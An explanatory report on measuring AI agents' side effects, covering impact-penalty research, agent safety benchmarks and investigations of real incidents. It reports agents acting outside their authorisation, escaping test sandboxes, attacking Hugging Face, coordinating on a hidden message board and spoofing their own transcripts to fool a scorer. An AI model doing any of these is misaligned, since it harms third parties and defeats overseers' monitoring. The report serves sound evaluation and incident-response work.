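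One experiment shows how much the baseline matters. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a certain square, which it can do without touching the dish. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had done nothing, the agent scored close to 1.

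That baseline fails in another case. An agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the rescue counts once.

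Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the driver does nothing. When the outcome is compared with that crash, the driver isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Attainable utility preservation

The stepwise baseline came from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Their own measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals the agent could still achieve instead of states it could still reach:

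penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Each *i* is an auxiliary goal, one the agent isn't pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, multiplies it by a chosen weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

For example, suppose that doing nothing leaves two auxiliary goals worth 10 and 6, and that an action would leave them worth 4 and 8. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, which is half of the 16 that the goals are worth together if the agent does nothing. With λ at 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, an action that earns a task reward of 1 is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.67.

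The formula penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can achieve more of every goal by disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hold an agent back from improving things.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds. It produced the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline did so in three and an ordinary learning agent in two. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. The researchers think this works because most goals depend on the same things, so an action that damages many random goals probably damages the ones people care about.

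These worlds were grids with a handful of objects, partly because a small world makes it easy to see which behaviour a formula produces. The calculations also limited their size. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and a system with only 20 yes-or-no settings has about a million states and a trillion pairs. The stepwise baseline needs a simulation of what would have happened without the agent. Attainable utility preservation doesn't need a value for every pair, but the version that passed all five tests relied on a perfect model of its world, and no company has such a model of its customers and partners.

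*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, which compare each proposed action with a cautious default.

### Checking the state after tool calls

Recent benchmarks of tool-using agents still compare states, but without the formulas. They check each change against a list of permitted changes or a reference solution, rather than estimating how much it matters.

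*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 tasks in a simulated office with email, a calendar and support tickets. Each task comes with a starting state, conditions that define success and a list of the changes the user has authorised. After a run, a program replays the agent's successful changes on the starting state, tests the conditions and flags every change that isn't on the list. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage that also has an internal ticket. An agent that sends the reply and also comments on the ticket completes the task but makes an unauthorised change.

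The researchers ran 11 models once on each task. Some tasks were clear, while others were deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The right response to an ambiguous task was to ask for clarification.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised change | The same, among successful runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,211 | 15.2% | 12.8% |
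| Ambiguous | 495 | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Clear | 1,716 | 8.4% | 4.1% |

About three-quarters of the unauthorised changes behind the 12.8% figure came from runs of ambiguous tasks, which all count as successful because those tasks have no success conditions. When the request was clear and the agent carried it out, 4.1% of runs included an unauthorised change.

Success rates were a poor guide to side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the conditions in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. On a subset of 115 tasks, instructing three models to confirm before acting reduced their unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

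SABench measures whether the user authorised a change, not whether the change did any damage. A stray internal comment counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. If only changes visible outside the office count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people who had not built the benchmark checked a sample of the flagged changes and agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 for which they reached a majority. Only the agent changes anything in the simulated office, so the starting state also shows what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This makes the baseline simple, but it means that no billing program reacts to the agent's changes.

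Comparing final states misses anything an agent did and then undid, such as deleting a file and creating it again. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found this gap in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common ranking of models by how well they call tools. The leaderboard's longer tests compare the final state of simulated services, including a file system and a travel agency, with the state after a reference solution. Extra calls don't lower a model's score if the final state and the expected results still match.

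Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the recorded conversations and saved the state after every call. They also ran each of the 128 available functions many times and compared the states before and after to learn what it does. Of these functions, 49 change something, and the researchers classed 24 of the 49 as destructive because those functions delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on a vehicle. When unrequested destructive calls counted as failures, the best of 11 open models lost 14.5 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The destructive class is broad because a vote from any one of four annotators (the two researchers and two Claude models) was enough to include a function. It includes unfollowing someone on a social network.

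Models also very rarely asked before acting. Of 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such call. That is a strict standard, because the user had already asked for the task. Adding labels like the MCP annotations described earlier to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models, so an organisation shouldn't expect a "destructive" label alone to make its agent more careful.

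### How many benchmarks cover surrounding systems

Few safety benchmarks test for effects beyond the system the agent acts on directly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that had appeared by March 2026. Three of them deal mainly with risks to the agent's environment and the wider ecosystem, and all three test agents in simulated households, with hazards such as fire. By this classification, none of the 40 deals mainly with effects on surrounding business systems. Direct side effects get more attention, as five benchmarks deal mainly with tool misuse, which includes accidentally deleting or overwriting data.

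Most of the tests are also far from real working conditions. Thirty-four of the 40 run in sandboxes, four use real tools inside containers, and one uses live systems. The review found more unsafe behaviour in the more realistic tests, although those tests also set different tasks. Twenty-four benchmarks, some of them among these 40, measure only safety, so an agent that refused all work could get a perfect score.

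The reviewers ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the four rank models consistently. A model that changes little outside its task in one trial may therefore do worse in another. The first author assigned the categories. The search ended before SABench and CAREFUL-Bench came out, so coverage has improved a little since.

### Unsanctioned actions in cyber tests

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran cyber tests that gave agents live internet access and the task of breaking into simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the agents could attack only those networks and had internet access so that they could download tools. The institute also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block misuse.

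In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that the institute had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

The task called for hacking and the filters were off, so the 8% doesn't apply to agents in ordinary use. The rate also differed greatly between models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that seven models took part. If each had the same number of runs, Mythos 5 went outside the test in about half of its runs.

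The system card OpenAI released with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, describes independent evaluations that found similar behaviour. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers. Supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software the victims rely on.

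Astra also sometimes asked for permission and then acted without receiving it. A request for approval is therefore a safeguard only if software outside the model blocks the action until someone answers.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests of browsing and office work, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave well in one kind of work and badly in another. A company that wants an agent for customer service learns more from the office tests, though it should remember that the developer ran them.

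### What a trial leaves out

Some effects appear only after a trial has ended. In the supplier's example, the comparison at 9:10 can't show the wrong address that the delivery partner's system copies overnight. In a similar example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent places a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. They let both versions of the world run on with the agent idle and compare them at each later step. The supplier could keep both copies running until the next morning, if the copies include the overnight program.

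Delays also change what the agent does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites an experiment by Li in which leading models repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes where the result of their first attempt was still pending or the same request had reached them twice. An agent that would send a payment twice under these conditions would look faultless in a trial where every tool replies immediately and every request arrives only once.

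People's reactions are harder to reproduce. A customer who receives a wrong invoice may pay it, ignore it or complain. Most test copies contain no customers, or only scripted ones. In the Berkeley tests, the scripted user never answers a question, so a model that stops to ask usually fails. Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who responds to proposals, and the models that ask gained up to four percentage points. This user still gives only fixed answers and can't tire of questions and start approving everything.

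Agents can also react to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a personnel agent that works with one agent for computer access and another for payroll. Testing the three separately would not be enough, just as it is not enough for combinations of tools. The paper recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The supplier might begin with simulated customers, then have the agent draft changes to real records without saving them, and then let it handle ten real customers.

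Finally, a comparison can show changes only in the recorded systems, and GuardedAct's replay tests have the same limit. The limit also applies within a single system. For instance, the Berkeley checker ignores which folder the agent is working in, so a move to the wrong folder can go undetected until a later call fails.

The supplier can reduce this gap by using an invented address that appears nowhere else. The next day, employees can search for it in every system they can open and ask the delivery partner to do the same. Any copy in an unexpected place reveals a connection missing from the list. The search won't find changes that don't include the address, such as a change to a driver's schedule.

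## Incident reports and the reconstruction of downstream effects

Researchers running a trial decide beforehand what to record, but investigators of a real incident have only whatever records the systems kept. Other organisations may hold some of those records.

### From one log to the next

Suppose a driver takes a table to the wrong house because the furniture supplier's agent entered a wrong street number the day before. An investigator can work backwards:

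1. The delivery partner's import log shows that the address came from the supplier in the overnight copy.
2. The change history of the supplier's customer database shows that the agent's account changed the address at 14:07. It also gives a request number.
3. The gateway's log lists the same request number, the arguments of the call and a session number.
4. The agent's transcript for that session contains the customer's email, with the right street number, and the agent's call, with the wrong one.

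Each step needs a value that appears in both records. If the agent shares an account with the sales staff and nothing records a request number, the investigator has to match entries by time and content. If the shared account makes 30 changes a minute and the two clocks may differ by up to ten seconds in either direction, about ten changes are possible matches. An unusual street number would probably identify the right one, but a common value such as "paid" might not. Giving each agent its own identity, as in NIST's identity tenets, would remove much of this guesswork.

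Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a missing record, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. Experts at a NIST workshop in May 2026 named this variability as an obstacle to investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with incidents, advises listing every identity an agent uses and mapping its data flows before an incident occurs.

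The records differ in who holds them and in how an agent could make them misleading:

| Record | Usual holder | What it can show | How an agent could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | Whoever runs the agent, often its vendor | What the model read, wrote and received | By controlling the machine that returns the tools' results |
| Gateway and network logs | The organisation whose network the agent uses | Which calls went out, when and where | By taking another route or taking over the gateway |
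| Receiving system's log | The owner of that system | What an account did there | By gaining administrator rights there |
| Identity records | The service that issues credentials | Who received which credential | By using someone else's credential |

A company that rents an agent from a vendor may therefore have no transcript, but it should have its own systems' logs. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence. It also recommends keeping the receiving system's log where the agent can't reach it, because an agent that gains administrator rights could otherwise edit that log too.

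### How two companies found they had the same incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They obtained both, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

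Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI, nothing at that point connected the alert to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Some of the credentials the agents collected were publicly available online, so a different intruder might have used the same ones. The server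 name and storage account made a coincidence much less likely.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first compromise of Hugging Face and almost eight weeks after the behaviour was first noticed.

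### What the investigators counted

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

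The message total comes from a copy of the store where the agents left their notes. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the prefix the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files, and one file could occupy thousands of entries. Reassembling the fragments left about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and a few thousand unclassified items. The total of 70,000 is therefore a reconstruction, but anyone with the same data could check it.

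To find the agents, OpenAI searched its transcripts for the name of the store followed by the start of that prefix. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, one per agent run, which is close to the figure of 1,200. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts in total, including those from an earlier, overlapping selection.

Wijk and colleagues also tested how complete this collection was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample is small enough that if, for example, 98 of the messages had a match, the true share could still be as low as 93%. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so they estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity.

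OpenAI's report lists the effects at Hugging Face. Agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, which caused Hugging Face's software to run the agents' code automatically. Someone closed the proposed change before it reached any live product.

OpenAI's investigation also led to parties other than the target. The agents had used one organisation's account for storage and taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. An investigator who looked only at Hugging Face's systems might have missed both.

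### What they had to infer

The figure of 700 participants is less certain than the message count because it depends on judging what each agent was trying to do. Some agents may have joined only briefly. The timing is also partly estimated because the transcripts didn't give the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues checked their estimation method against exact times for 20 actions.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. The models' written reasoning favours this second explanation. Hugging Face's records could show the order in which the agents tried things, but little about why. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write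 the company's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers noticed no outright lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

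### Transcripts that recorded the wrong command

Some of the agents altered their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcript to check how they had solved the task. They developed a way to show one command in the transcript while a different one ran. In a test of this method, the transcript shows an agent running a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output shown is "SPOOFTEST".

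Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small and obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some known cases and a careful substitution would be harder to detect.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which appears to contradict the other report. Both could be right if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after the software wrote it. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the software may have recorded the reply accurately, but the reply didn't come from the command shown beside it. Protecting a stored transcript from later changes doesn't solve this problem, so an investigator would need a separate record, kept outside the agent's control, of the commands the machine executed.

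### What stayed unknown

Agents had administrator rights over the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out. They also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how much damage Hugging Face suffered, whether agents used the same board to attack others, or what in the models' training had caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that an investigation that included causes in training could take weeks or months.

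OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some editing decisions. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Such access would make the findings more independent, but investigators would still have to deal with missing and false entries.

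### Three other incidents

In another case, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI during a cyber test. The package ran on 15 systems, including one belonging to a security company. The Mitiga executive writes that the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the tests back to April. Neither account makes clear how long the package went unnoticed or what it changed on the 15 systems.

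In the third case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If the agency did the same, it would have had six days to save its records of the event before deletion began. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it took to report it, so they don't show which step was slow.

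In the fourth case, human intruders stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connect it to their customer records, often held in Salesforce. Google's threat researchers reported in August 2025 that the intruders had used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700.

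The theft didn't require the chat agent to do anything wrong. Each customer had given Drift permission to read its records, and anyone who held the token could use that permission. In Salesforce's logs, the thieves' requests appeared under the name of an application the customer had approved, so an investigator who relied on the name alone would have blamed the wrong party. Google found that the thieves had deleted records of their queries but that Salesforce's logs remained intact.

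| Case | Delay | Systems reached | Confirmed changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 8 days from first compromise to OpenAI's alert | 41 servers and several other systems | Commands run; a private repository altered | OpenAI |
| Anthropic package, 2026 | Unknown for the package | 15 | Package ran; no further changes reported | TechRadar; Anadolu Agency for the disclosure |
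| Medicare portal, 2026 | 84 days from access to notification | 1 portal | None reported | TechRadar |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | 12 days from first known theft to cancelled tokens | Over 700 organisations potentially | Data copied; query records deleted | Google |

The delays measure different things and depend on the starting point, so they don't show which company was quickest. Salesloft later said that the intruder had been in its GitHub account since March 2025, and counting from then would make the delay about five months instead of 12 days. The numbers of systems aren't comparable either, since one of Drift's 700 organisations could own thousands of servers.

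### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their document uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had told US agencies to use that term.

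The document's central concept is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards set by the operator. Those limits may define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and may be explicit or implicit. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

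An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email or a tool's description is an adversarial source, so an agent that obeys the instruction has not taken an uninstructed action. The reason, according to National Law Review, is that the AI is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cyberattack. The definition therefore depends on whether the agent itself departed from its task.

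Applied to the furniture supplier's agent, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds a password and cancels an invoice that nobody asked it to touch | Control incident, if significant | Nobody directed it to |
| Agent tries this and the gateway stops it | Near-miss | The attempt could have become an incident |
| Agent sends out order data because of a hidden instruction in an email | Not a control incident | The attacker directed it to |
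| Agent enters the wrong street number during a permitted update | Not a control incident | It made a mistake but broke no limit |

The distinction is useful to a company that trains models, because the training may be at fault if an agent breaks its limits on its own initiative, while an injected instruction points to weak protection against outside text. But the customer whose data the agent sent out suffers the same harm either way. A register of control incidents would also leave out every successful attack that used poisoned tool descriptions.

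The Hugging Face attack fits the definition, but awkwardly, because agents on the message board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. The agents giving the assignments weren't the operator, and if they counted as an "adversarial source", the definition would exclude the largest known case of this kind.

Several of the practices would help with tracing. The agencies advise companies to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that include rejected actions. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. The METR analysis, published seven weeks earlier, only partly met the second recommendation, because its AI agents, like the original model, came from OpenAI. National Law Review warns that keeping all this evidence may conflict with rules on privacy and data retention,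 and advises companies to settle this before an incident.

### The organisations on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive welcomes the document but objects that it was written for the laboratories and leaves out their victims. The executive says none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The document covers monitoring of the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network, but not the identities and tokens an agent uses to act on someone else's system. Its instructions are for a laboratory to revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves the affected company to find and cancel its own.

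The document asks laboratories to notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including parties that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own investigators. This would cover both Hugging Face and the organisation whose account the agents used for storage. According to the document, the practices may also apply to companies that use agents. NIST is working on wider guidance, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for advice on incidents with autonomous agents and on the logs needed to investigate them.

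A shared transcript would partly answer the objection, because it would give an affected company evidence it could never collect itself. But the practices are voluntary, and neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a deadline for the notice. A warning after 84 days could satisfy the request and still arrive too late for the company to use its logs. The Vanguard USA notes that a US Senate bill would set a 72-hour limit for security incidents, but only for large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon.

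The executive recommends that companies keep their logs for longer than 90 days, publish a contact address that laboratories can find, and include notification terms in every contract for an agent. Those terms wouldn't have helped Services Australia if it had no contract with OpenAI, but keeping logs longer would have given it more than six days.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the number of actions in which one could have occurred, and neither is known. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, and uses laboratory reports and other documented cases to estimate that the real number is over 80. The article doesn't list these cases, so readers can't use it to check the higher figure.

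The total number of actions is even less certain. To take invented but possible figures, 80 noticed incidents in a billion tool calls would be a rate of one in 12.5 million calls, while 80 in 100 billion would be one in 1.25 billion. If people had noticed only a tenth of the incidents, each rate would be ten times higher. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

Incident counts leave out incidents that nobody notices. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A less visible mistake, such as a wrong address on the account of a customer who never orders again, might never be noticed. Long detection delays also make recent months look safer than they were. If delays of 72 to 84 days are common, a count made in mid-October will miss many of the incidents that began after late July.

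Incident counts also depend on the unit. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 700 participating agents or 41 compromised servers. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one with more problems. The 30 disclosures come from training and evaluation at four laboratories, so they provide little evidence about the agents that ordinary businesses use.

Even when the total number of agents is known, the share that attacked other systems describes only the conditions of that test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But the conditions were unusual. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to compromise other systems can fall more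 than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its public products.

Better reporting would reduce some of these gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes a standard format for reporting incidents and near-misses that includes blocked attempts. NIST (2026) reported repeated requests for guidance on monitoring AI systems in use, including through field studies. A single organisation can already run a small field study, because its gateway records how many calls its agents made.

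The supplier could pick 1,000 of its agent's emails at random and trace each one through its own systems and, if the partner agrees, the partner's. Even if it found no unintended effects, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about one unintended effect every seven hours at the permitted 50 emails an hour.
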